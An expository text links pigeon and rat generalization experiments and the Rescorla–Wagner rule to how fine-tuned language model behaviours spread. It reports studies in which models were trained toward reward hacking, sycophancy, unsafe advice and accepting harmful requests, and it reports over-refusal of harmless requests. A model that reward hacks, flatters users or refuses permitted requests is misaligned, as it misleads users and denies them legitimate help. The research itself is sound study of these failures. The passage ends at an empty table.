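If Guttman and Kalish's pigeons got their gradient from experience with colors, birds without that experience should have a flat one. Several laboratories raised birds without it to test this, and *Attention & Categorization* reviews the results. Riley and Leuin kept newly hatched birds in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometers, and taught them to peck at a disk of the same color. A week later they tested the birds with two colors they had never seen. The birds pecked more at 569 nanometers, the closer of the two to the training color, than at 550, so they showed a gradient without ever having compared colors.

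Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel similarly raised birds with a single tone and found flat gradients. Peterson tested ducklings raised in the same yellow light as Riley and Leuin's birds, but over a wider range of wavelengths. The ducklings' gradients were much flatter than those of normally raised ducklings, although responding may have dropped slightly over the range that Riley and Leuin used.

Neither school is entirely right. Birds seem to have some built-in tendency to treat similar colors as similar, and ordinary visual experience strengthens it a great deal. For pitch, the slope of the generalization gradient depends on learning. Whether a response is at all narrow without discrimination training therefore depends on the learner and the dimension, and an experimenter has to measure it.

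More sessions of rewarded training also steepen the gradient. Hearst and Koresko rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key with a vertical line on it, for 2, 4, 7 or 14 sessions of 50 minutes, and then tested lines at nine angles. After 2 sessions, the birds pecked about 50% more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one. After 14 sessions, they pecked more than three times as much, even though no line had ever served as S−. In contrast, Thomas and colleagues generally found that gradients widened as the delay between training and test grew, possibly because the birds forgot some of what distinguished the trained cue.

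### Shepard's law

All these curves have a physical quantity on the horizontal axis, such as nanometers or hertz, and a physical step need not be an equal step for the animal. People hear two notes an octave apart as more alike than two notes slightly closer together, although the octave is the bigger difference in frequency. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that the irregularities disappear if we replace physical distance with psychological distance. The probability of responding to a new cue as to the trained one then follows a single formula:

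g(d) = e^(−kd)

In this formula, d is the psychological distance between the two cues, k is a positive number that sets how steep the curve is, and g is the strength of generalization, equal to 1 at the trained cue. Each added unit of distance multiplies responding by the same fraction. If k is 0.5, responding falls to 61% of its level at the trained cue after one unit, 37% after two and 22% after three.

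The law can be tested even though researchers infer psychological distance from the same responses that it describes. They measure how often subjects generalize between every pair in a set of cues, then look for a way to arrange the cues as points in a space, usually with one to three dimensions, so that more generalization always means less distance. This assumes that generalization falls with distance, but not the shape of the curve. Twenty cues make 190 pairs, and a two-dimensional map of them has only 40 coordinates, so most data would not fit well. Shepard found that when a map did fit, the curve was close to exponential, for both people and pigeons. Ken Cheng later found the same in honeybees searching for sugar water in containers at various distances from the original one.

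Shepard also gave a reason for the shape. A bird that has eaten one good earthworm and meets a slightly different one has to guess whether the new worm is also of the edible kind, because it doesn't know how much that kind varies. In a simple example, the worms differ only in length, and the range of edible lengths is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4 units wide. A range of width w that includes the first worm also includes a worm d units longer with probability 1 − d/w, or zero if d is larger than w. For a difference of 1 unit, the three probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.42. For differences of 2 and 3 units, the averages are 0.17 and 0.08. Each extra unit reduces the probability to between 40% and 50% of its previous value, so the curve is close to exponential. Other reasonable guesses about the widths give similar curves.

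On this account, generalization is a guess about consequences, and the bird can make that guess even when it sees that the worms differ. This fits the color gradients, which did not follow the pigeons' ability to tell hues apart. When cues are so alike that the learner confuses them, the curve can be rounder at the top. Critics pointed to such results, and Shepard replied that his law was not meant to describe confusion.

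The law describes a gradient once the distances are known, but it doesn't predict how training will change those distances. Shepard's reasoning does explain why a neighboring S− narrows the response, since an unrewarded tone at 950 Hz rules out every range that includes 950. But using silence as the S− also turned the flat gradient into a peaked one, even though silence rules out no range of pitches. To explain that, we need an account of how cues share control of the response.

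### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known such account in 1972, partly to explain blocking and overshadowing, two effects in which one cue keeps another from gaining control. They wrote it for classical conditioning, so applying it to pecking for grain is a simplification. Every cue has a strength, V, and after each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

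ΔV = α × β × (λ − V_total)

V_total is the combined strength of all the cues on the trial. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, here 1 for food and 0 for no food. α depends on the cue's salience (how noticeable it is), and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The bracketed term measures surprise. When the cues together already predict the food completely, the term is zero and no strength changes.

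Let A be what all contexts share, such as the box and the lit key, and let X be the special cue, such as a tone. Suppose they are equally salient, with α × β equal to 0.2 for both, and food follows whenever A and X appear together. On the first trial, the surprise is 1, so each cue gains 0.2. Their total is then 0.4, so the surprise on the second trial is 0.6, and each gains 0.12, reaching 0.32. After the third trial, each is at about 0.39. The gains keep shrinking as the total approaches 1, with A and X approaching 0.5 each.

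In contexts without the special cue X, A still has a strength of 0.5, so half the response appears. More training of the same kind won't reduce this, because the food no longer surprises the animal and neither strength can change.

The solution is to add trials with A alone and no food, while continuing to reward A and X together. On the first unrewarded trial, A predicts 0.5 but no food comes, so A loses 0.2 × 0.5 and drops to 0.4. On the next rewarded trial, the two cues total only 0.9. This is 0.1 too low, so each cue gains 0.02, leaving A at 0.42 and X at 0.52. Each round weakens A and strengthens X. The changes stop only when the predictions are correct on both kinds of trial, which requires A to be 0 and X to be 1. The animal then responds at full strength, but only when X is present.

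Pavlov had seen the same sequence in the laboratory. According to a passage Dinsmoor quotes, a dog new to conditioning at first reacted to the whole experimental setting, from the moment it entered the room, and stopped doing so once it had learned the particular signal for food. The long waits between meals worked as unrewarded trials of A. Pavlov's discrimination training with two shapes of light, in which food followed a circle but not a square, also began with some salivation to both. *SSCC TD* reproduces that course in a simulation with temporal-difference learning, a descendant of the Rescorla–Wagner rule that updates its predictions from moment to moment.

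### When the shared cues are more salient

Assuming equal salience favors X, since A includes everything else in the situation. If A is instead three times as salient as X, with α × β at 0.3 for A and 0.1 for X, then A gains three times as much associative strength on every rewarded trial. They end at 0.75 and 0.25, so three quarters of the response appears without X.

Discrimination training still brings the strength of A to 0 and that of X to 1, but it takes longer because X's strength has further to rise and rises more slowly. The table gives the strengths after successive rounds of one unrewarded trial of A followed by one rewarded trial of A with X.

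| Rounds | A and X, equally salient | A and X, with A three times as salient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.42 and 0.52 | 0.59 and 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.26 and 0.64 | 0.40 and 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.17 and 0.77 | 0.30 and 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.07 and 0.90 | 0.17 and 0.74 |

When A is more salient, the misplaced response takes 20 rounds to fall to 0.17, compared with 10 when the cues are equally salient.

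The rewarded trials are as necessary as the unrewarded ones. If the trainer stopped rewarding A with X and gave only unrewarded trials of A, then in the equal case A would fall to 0 while X stayed at 0.5, and the animal would lose half its response where the trainer wanted it. Another long block of rewarded trials would split the missing 0.5 between the two cues, raising A to 0.25 and X to 0.75. After a further pair of blocks, A would be at 0.125 and X at 0.875. Long alternating blocks therefore reach the same end point as mixed trials, although the misplaced response partly returns after every rewarded block. Davis (1964), in *The Influence of Trial Sequence in Discrimination Learning*, a thesis that Jenkins supervised, found that pigeons learned a discrimination at least as well from a blocked sequence of trials as from a random one.

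### Applying the rule to the tones

To apply the rule to pitch, we can treat a tone as a bundle of features, some of which it shares with other tones. Let A again be the box and the lit key, T whatever all tones have in common, and F what is special to 1,000 Hz and absent even from 950 Hz. Suppose A is eight times as salient as T or F. The rule then gives these final strengths for the three kinds of training:

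| Training | A | T | F | Response to a different tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone always present | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tone or silence | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 Hz or 950 Hz | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the tone is always present, changing its pitch removes only a tenth of the response, so the gradient looks flat. Using silence as S− removes the box's share and divides it between the tone's two features, so pitch now controls half the response. The 950 Hz tone contains both T and A, so withholding food at 950 Hz removes the strength of both, and only the feature special to 1,000 Hz keeps any. The exact numbers depend on the assumed saliences, and real tones share features by degrees, so responding would change gradually with pitch rather than in steps. But the order of the three gradients matches the order Jenkins and Harrison found, and the calculation doesn't require the bird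 to learn separately that pitch is relevant.

Hearst and Koresko's result is harder for the Rescorla–Wagner rule to explain. Under the rule, when every trial includes the same cues and ends in reward, the cues' strengths grow in fixed proportion. The ratio between responding to the trained line and responding to a very different one should therefore stay the same from the second session to the fourteenth, but it more than doubled. Pecking rates need not be proportional to strengths, which may explain some of this. Alternatively, the birds may have looked at the line more as training went on. That would fit Dinsmoor's emphasis on observing, and it would mean that salience, which the rule treats as fixed, changes with experience.

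Fine-tuning a language model is comparable to the first phase, in which every rewarded trial contains both A and X. In Zhao and colleagues' goblin training, every example likewise had the same system prompt, and none paired a different prompt with a goblin-free answer. If response rates were proportional to strengths, dividing the goblin rate under other prompts by the rate under the training prompt would give the share of control held by the shared cues (A). That share is about 70% for Qwen3-4B and 84% for Llama-3.1-8B, and for reward hacking it is nearly 100% in both models. Rates may not be proportional to strengths in a language model, but the rule does predict a large share for A when X is one bland sentence at the start of the text.

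## What plays the part of distance in a language model

In pigeon experiments, the distance between two colors can be measured as the difference between their wavelengths. A language model's contexts have no such scale. Requests for a birthday toast and a condolence letter differ in topic and mood, but both ask for a short personal message. We can't tell from reading them which of these facts will determine whether a model trained to joke in toasts also jokes in condolence letters. A useful measure of distance has to predict whether a trained behavior will spread. Researchers have tried computing one from the model's weights, from its internal state, and from the meaning of the text.

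### The effect of one training step

Suppose training raises the probability of a joking reply y in context x. One training step changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability. The list of these effects, with one number for every weight, is the weight gradient, written ∇ log π(y | x). (It is unrelated to the generalization gradient of a pigeon.) If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the weights θ change by

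Δθ = η ∇ log π(y | x)

Now take another context, x′. Over such a small step, the log-probability of the same reply in x′ changes almost in a straight line with the weights. We can therefore multiply the change in each weight by that weight's effect in x′ and add up the results:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ η ∇ log π(y | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The dot stands for the inner product, this sum of products over all the weights. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of η. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) uses the same expansion for simple classifiers. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), derives it step by step, and *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies it to language models.

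In a toy model with four weights, the log-odds of a joke are the sum of the weights of the features in a request. A toast request has the features "short message", "addressed to a person" and "party". A condolence request has the first two and "death". All weights start at 0, so the probability of a joke is 50% in both contexts. The derivative of the log-probability of a joke with respect to the weight of each feature present is then 0.5. With a learning rate η of 0.1, one step of training on toasts raises each of the toast's three weights by 0.05. This raises the log-odds of a joke in toasts by 0.15, and the probability to 53.7%. Condolences share two of the three changed features, so their log-odds rise by 0.10, and the probability to 52.5%.

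The toy model is closely related to the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If the output were the plain sum of the weights and training reduced its squared error, the update would be exactly that rule, with η in place of α × β. In Ren's derivation, the rule's surprise term corresponds to the gap between the model's current prediction and the desired reply. This gap drives the update, so an example that the model already predicts perfectly no longer changes its behavior, in that context or elsewhere.

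In a real language model, nearly every weight contributes to every reply, so the inner product is zero only if the positive and negative products happen to cancel exactly. It could still be tiny, since two random lists of four billion numbers are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00002. Shared weights therefore make some spillover nearly certain, but not necessarily large. Spillover is large when two contexts use the weights in similar ways, as they often do, because the language, the chat markers and much of what goes into writing a joke are the same in both. The inner product can also be negative, in which case training the behavior in one context suppresses it in the other.

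Ren calls the matrix of these inner products a "model-specific similarity measurement". In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one training step on a "4" made the answer "4" more likely for a "9", which looks similar, and had almost no effect for a "0".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found the same pattern in refusals. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How to kill a python process", above 20%. They then computed the inner products for the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between harmful and merely alarming requests was high throughout training. Even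 for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal rose to about 10% partway through.

The formula describes one training step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and the weight gradients change along the way. Ren's analysis requires only that the ranking of similarities stay roughly stable, as it did for most of the digit network's training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) showed that if a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed table of these inner products. The first-order approximation is therefore most reliable when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

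### Tangent-space overlap

One inner product compares two contexts, but Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved a result in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* about a whole fine-tuning run and a whole population of other inputs. They use "spillover" for any change in the model's outputs on those inputs, wanted or not, which is broader than the meaning used here.

Their theorem starts from the weight gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples. The linear combinations of these gradients form the fine-tuning tangent space. While the weights stay near their starting point, training can move them only within this space. Moving the weights one unit in any direction within the space produces some typical (root-mean-square) change in the outputs on the other inputs. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the smallest such change across all directions in the space.

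For a linear model, the proof is short. Let r be the total size of the errors that fine-tuning has to correct, and σ the largest change in the training outputs that one unit of weight movement can produce. Correcting the errors then takes a movement of at least r/σ. That movement lies in the tangent space, where every unit changes the other outputs by at least γ. So

typical change on other inputs ≥ γ × r / σ

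If r is 1, σ is 2 and γ is 0.4, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the outputs elsewhere must change by at least 0.2. With a single training example, the bound is the first-order formula averaged over the other inputs. For nonlinear models, Awasthi and colleagues proved a bound of the same form with a constant factor, if the errors are small and the weight gradients change slowly.

Developers often try to protect a model's other behavior by keeping the weight changes small, with low learning rates, early stopping or a penalty on weight movement. The theorem shows why this may fail. A penalty shortens the movement but doesn't necessarily change its direction, and any movement shorter than r/σ leaves some training errors uncorrected. The proof relies on the movement being small, because that keeps it inside the tangent space. In an experiment with one attention layer and a small network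 on top, a penalty greatly reduced weight movement, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested whether distance between inputs predicts spillover. They trained small models on two populations of artificial inputs, A and B, changed the labels of a few inputs from A, fine-tuned on those, and measured the change on B. Spillover rose with the number of directions the two populations shared. It also rose when they instead gave B the same center as A but up to 80 times the variance, even though this put B farther from the fine-tuning examples.

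This rules out the idea that distant inputs are safe, but the test didn't vary distance alone. In a linear model, the weight gradient is the input itself, so inputs from the more spread-out population have larger gradients, and their outputs change more when the weights change. B became more sensitive as it moved away, so the experiment doesn't show whether distance would matter among equally sensitive inputs.

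The theorem is also limited in how well it describes language models. It assumes squared error, whereas language models train on log-probabilities. It covers only a few fine-tuning examples and weakens as their number grows, because γ is the smallest value over all directions and each new example can add a direction with little effect elsewhere. An overlap of zero therefore doesn't guarantee zero spillover. The experiments used only simple models, and Awasthi and colleagues say confirming the explanation in real language models will take more detailed work.

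Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide some evidence from real models. They fine-tuned five language models to give unsafe advice on one topic, medicine or extreme sports, and counted unsafe replies on that topic and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the training time and other settings. For each pair of topics, the results from all five models fell close to one line:

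Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If a were −0.5 and b were 0.6, a model with 50% unsafe replies on the training topic would have 31% on the other topic, and a model with 84% would have 54%.

Two common ways of restraining fine-tuning barely changed the slope b: weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. In the model studied most closely, neither changed the slope by more than 0.13 for any pair of topics. Both reduced spread mainly by making the model learn less, as the theorem would suggest.

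The first-order formula could also explain the straight lines, though Mukherjee and colleagues don't make this argument. In the toy model, the log-odds of a joke rise two thirds as fast in condolences as in toasts at every step. Plotting the two rates against each other on a log-odds scale, which closely resembles the probit scale, therefore gives a straight line with a slope of 2/3. If the inner products in a real model also keep roughly the same ratio during training, the slope measures how close two topics are.

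That closeness depends on which weights the trainers update, because the inner product includes only those weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of a model, the slope from medical advice to home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

### Distance from the default persona

Computing gradients for billions of weights takes a lot of compute, and the results are hard to interpret. The persona hierarchy model of Zhao and colleagues uses a simpler distance. A model with no system prompt behaves as a helpful assistant, which they call the default persona. A system prompt can bring out a different local persona, such as a detective, but they propose that the default persona still influences behavior. If so, training in a context close to the default persona should change something that all contexts share, while training in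 a distant context should mainly change the local persona.

A preliminary experiment illustrates this continuing influence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests until it accepted all of them. When they then added a system prompt telling it to refuse, the model still accepted 26.2% of the requests, whereas the untrained model accepted none.

The main experiment covered four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, reward hacking, and sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem). The researchers trained two models on each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to descriptions of an angel, a merchant and an artificial being made by alchemy.

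Before any of this training, they measured each prompt's distance from the default, which was no system prompt. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token, at the last token of the input. They averaged these activations to get a "persona vector" for the prompt. The distance was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this vector and the default's vector, averaged over the model's middle layers.

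Prompts farther from the default produced narrower behavior. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness between prompts in Qwen and a third in Llama. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues say distance can rank training contexts but can't predict how far a given behavior will spread.

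They also used activation patching to find which part of the input a learned behavior depends on. While the fine-tuned model read an input, they replaced its activations at certain tokens in one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning. If the behavior then became rarer, the replaced activations had helped produce it. Patching the system prompt tokens had the larger effect in models with narrow behavior, while patching the assistant header, the marker tokens that open the model's reply, had the larger effect in models with broad behavior. For example, in the model that had learned reward hacking under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the header at a single layer lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

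The header appears in every conversation, like the box and the lit key in the pigeon's training. This connects the persona distance to the first-order formula. If training changes how a model processes tokens that all contexts contain, the change will affect replies in all of them.

Correlation alone can't show that closeness to the default causes the spread, since a prompt about alchemy differs from a bland one in many ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran two interventions. In the first, they trained a behavior without a system prompt, then trained the same behavior or another one under a different prompt. The earlier training made the later behavior spread more. When both stages taught goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Part of this drop is unsurprising, because the first stage alone already brought goblins into 46.4% of replies under other prompts. But the second stage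 raised that rate to 68.0%, whereas the same training without a first stage left it at 0.4%. In a cleaner test, they taught different behaviors in the two stages. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4 when goblin training came first.

The second intervention changed the distance directly. The researchers matched a prompt describing a playful, nerdy mentor to having no system prompt, by training the model to continue 8,000 web texts under the playful prompt as it would with no system prompt. The model learned none of the behaviors from these texts. The researchers then trained each behavior under the playful prompt as before. For comparison, they also matched the playful prompt to other personas and, in one case, matched two prompts unrelated to the later training.

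| Training before the behavior | Distance of playful prompt from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful matched to an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful matched to an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful matched to a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
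| An echo matched to an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the playful prompt to the default removed almost all of its distance and all of the narrowness of reward hacking. This is good evidence that closeness to the default causes spread, but the table also shows effects that distance doesn't explain. The goblin behavior stayed narrow even when the distance had nearly vanished. The unrelated matching in the last row hardly changed the distance but still reduced the narrowness of sycophancy by nine points, so some of the other reductions may come from extra training of any sort. All the contexts were fixed system prompts, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the relationship holds when the context comes from a user's tone or from earlier in the conversation.

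### Distance in meaning

Human readers most naturally think of the distance between two texts as semantic, or how much they differ in what they are about. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations and then tested on direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that reveals gender bias. The shift in opinion shrank as the questions moved further in meaning from the training conversations, as it would along a generalization gradient. But the training still affected the gender-bias task.

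The same work describes a second kind of training, on invented documents presenting facts about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This training changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. How quickly an effect fades with distance in meaning therefore depends on the form of the training, which the semantic distance between two questions can't reflect.

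Other experiments found effects much farther from the training topic. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with factually defensible answers that leaned left or right. The models' answers moved in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. These topics are far from economics in subject matter, but people's opinions on them tend to correlate with their opinions on economics, so a model may have learned from ordinary text to treat them as close.

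That explanation doesn't fit every case. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, as associations between regions and politics would suggest. Both models' political beliefs moved well away from the original model's, but their answers were usually similar to each other and showed no clear political lean.

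Semantic distance also differs from the distance computed from weight gradients. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) found little correlation between the two. Inputs with similar meanings can push the weights in opposite directions, and unrelated inputs can push them the same way. One reason is that a weight gradient depends on the reply as well as the prompt. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbor's python?" share most of their words, but the first calls for an explanation and the second probably calls for a refusal.

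The persona distance may match the weight gradients better. Lu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the inner product of two prompts' weight gradients can't exceed a weighted measure of how similar their activations are, apart from a small error. Training on one prompt should therefore have little effect on another with very different activations. Similar activations allow a large inner product but don't guarantee one. The bound also uses a different measure of similarity from the cosine between persona vectors, and Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their distances with weight gradients.

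### Looking for a smooth gradient

The closest match to a pigeon's gradient comes from networks far smaller than a language model. He and Su trained small networks to separate two classes of points in artificial data. They updated the network on one point and measured how much its output changed at another, as a fraction of the change at the first. This fraction shrank gradually as the points got farther apart along the surface on which the data lay, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92 on two data sets. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14, so the smooth decline depends on the network being nonlinear, as language models are.

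None of these measures yields such a curve for language models. The political experiment used only a few kinds of question, enough to show a decline but not its shape. The persona experiments covered many prompts, but they measured each training prompt's distance from the default persona, whereas a pigeon's gradient plots responses against each test cue's distance from the trained one. With a comparable measure for pigeons, an experimenter could use the training color to predict how widely a bird would generalize, but not which other colors it would peck at.

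The fall-off also depends on the behavior. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions and tested them on finance, security and sports. The rates of sycophancy on the new topics were almost the same as on the training topic, whichever layers they trained. This is a flat gradient, like the one for pigeons that always heard the tone when grain was available. Unsafe advice from the same kind of training was less common on new topics than on the training topic, by an amount that depended on the pair of topics. A single set of distances between topics can't explain both results unless each behavior has its own scale.

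Shepard inferred psychological distances from the responses themselves, but a distance has to be the same in both directions, and spillover often isn't. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover between traits rather than contexts. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation and spitefulness, one at a time and measured the change in all the others. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the trained one. The effect of training trait A on trait B correlated only weakly with the effect of training B on A under supervised fine-tuning (0.18), and more strongly under reinforcement learning (0.56).

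Hunter and colleagues also compared ways to forecast the spread from supervised fine-tuning. Correlations between personality traits in humans predicted it at 0.32, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well. Using a system prompt to instruct the model to show the trait, then measuring how its other traits changed, reached 0.58. The results of the same fine-tuning on other models predicted it best, at 0.71. For now, a developer can learn more about how far a behavior will spread from a trial run than from any of these general rules.

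## Which cue takes control of a behavior

A trial run can show how far a behavior has spread, but not which part of the training context triggers it. Suppose every birthday toast in a training set mentions a party and ends with an exclamation mark. The trainers intend the party to be the cue for joking, but a model that joked at any exclamation mark would do equally well on these examples. It might then joke with a user who writes "My father died!" Animal researchers have studied how cues that appear together divide control of a response, and a 2026 study traced similar accidents to particular fine-tuning data.

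### Two pigeons and one compound cue

*La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes in detail a well-known experiment that George Reynolds published in 1961. Reynolds trained two pigeons to peck at a key. When the key showed a white triangle on a red background, pecking earned grain about once every three minutes. When it showed a white circle on green, pecking earned nothing. After six sessions, Reynolds stopped the grain and showed each shape on a black background and each color with no shape. One bird pecked more at the triangle, and the other pecked more at plain red, although both had earned their grain by pecking at the same combination and had no reason to prefer one part to the other.

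Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a cue. Later experiments weakened that conclusion. Farthing and Hearst found that color tended to gain more control than shape. Wilkie and Mason trained birds on a compound cue, then rewarded pecks at each part separately and compared how quickly the birds learned. By this measure, both parts had gained some control, so an animal can learn about a cue that it seems to ignore in a simple test. Still, Lea and Wills's (2008) review of the animal research, *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, found that animals often discriminate by one dominant dimension.

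### Overshadowing and blocking

In overshadowing, a cue gains less control because it appears together with a stronger one. Ivan Pavlov reported the effect in dogs, and Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1967), reproduced it in rats. Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock, and the rats learned to stop pressing during the cue. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, the presses during the cue divided by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing.

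Rats received eight shocks, each after a light and a faint noise presented together. When the cues were then tested separately, the light gave a ratio of 0.03 and the noise gave 0.42. The light controlled the rats' behavior almost entirely, although rats learn to fear the same noise when it is the only cue.

In blocking, a cue gains little control because the animal has already learned that another cue predicts the outcome. Kamin used a louder noise here, and the light did not completely overshadow it. The table combines results from that report and its companion, Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*.

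| Training, with a shock on every trial | Suppression ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise | 0.05 |
| 8 trials of light and noise, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| 4 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise | 0.26 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise | 0.45 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 24 of light and noise | 0.45 |
| 24 trials of noise, no light | 0.44 |

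Rats that already feared the noise learned almost nothing about the light, even over 24 trials. They had noticed it, because they pressed slightly more when it was first added than they had during the noise alone. Kamin then made the light informative by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps when he added the light. The ratio for the light was then 0.14, so most of the blocking had disappeared. Rats that received the stronger shock from the beginning had a ratio of 0.36, which suggests that the change in the shock mattered more than its strength. Herbert Jenkins, who ran the tone experiments, got very similar results with pigeons working for food. Kamin explained his own results by proposing that animals learn about a cue only when the outcome surprises them.

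The surprise term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule expresses this idea. Fine-tuning works similarly, since a model learns little from examples it already predicts well. Suppose early training has made a model refuse every request that contains an alarming word. Later examples that pair such words with real danger will produce only small updates because the model already refuses, so the danger itself may gain little control over refusal. The order of the training data could therefore affect which cue a model uses.

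### Relative validity

A cue can also lose control to a better predictor when training on both starts at the same time. Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price showed this in 1968 with two groups of animals. Cue C appeared on every trial, together with either P or Q. In the first group, food always followed C with P and never followed C with Q. In the second group, food followed each pair half the time. Food therefore followed C equally often in both groups, but the first group responded less when the experimenters presented C alone. P and Q perfectly predicted whether food would come in the first group, but predicted it no better than C did in the second. *Effect of Relative Stimulus Validity* reports the same effect in rats, with cues that suppressed licking.

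The Rescorla–Wagner rule can reproduce this result if food changes a cue's strength faster than the absence of food does. With equally salient cues and a learning rate twice as high for food, C ends at 0.33, P at 0.67 and Q at −0.33 in the first group. In the second group, C averages 0.44. If the two learning rates are equal, C ends at 0.33 in both groups, so the explanation depends on the rates being unequal.

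In all these experiments, how much control a cue gains depends on which other cues accompany it as well as on how often reward follows. To predict what a model will learn from the exclamation marks in its toasts, a trainer therefore has to look at the rest of the data too.

### Searching for misplaced behaviors

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many collections, each meant to teach something different, such as coding or refusing. Each collection also has accidental features, like a favorite phrase or a particular way of writing formulas. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn to use these features as cues. They call the problem chunky post-training because the data comes in chunks and the fine-tuning stages are also known as post-training.

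One of their examples is the question "Is 5+8=13?" Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They then asked a similar question in many wordings, 20 times each. The model answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the error. In another case, a parent wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 about having accidentally locked a child in a room, and the model treated the message as an amusing riddle.

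To find such cases without reading millions of conversations, they built an automatic search called SURF. It starts from a written description of a behavior and of when that behavior is out of place. It also has a long list of features that a prompt can have, such as being in Russian or restricting the answer to yes or no, which a language model extracted from the prompts in a public fine-tuning data set. The search then repeats these steps:

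1. Draw up to five features and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. Send each prompt to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the description. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far, and give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
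5. Use those weights to draw the features for the next round.

If financial vocabulary appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is their sum, 170. A feature that appears only in one kept prompt with a score of 40 has a weight of 40, so the next round draws financial vocabulary about four times as often. Scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search ends with a different set of features, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches at once.

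They ran the search on models current in late 2025 and on the older Tülu 3. For each model, they looked for five behaviors in the wrong context: writing code, analyzing a problem while ignoring the user's distress or other needs, using mathematics, contradicting a user who is right, and refusing a harmless request. The table gives the percentage of each search's final 75 outputs that were real violations.

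| Model | Refusal | Contradiction | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
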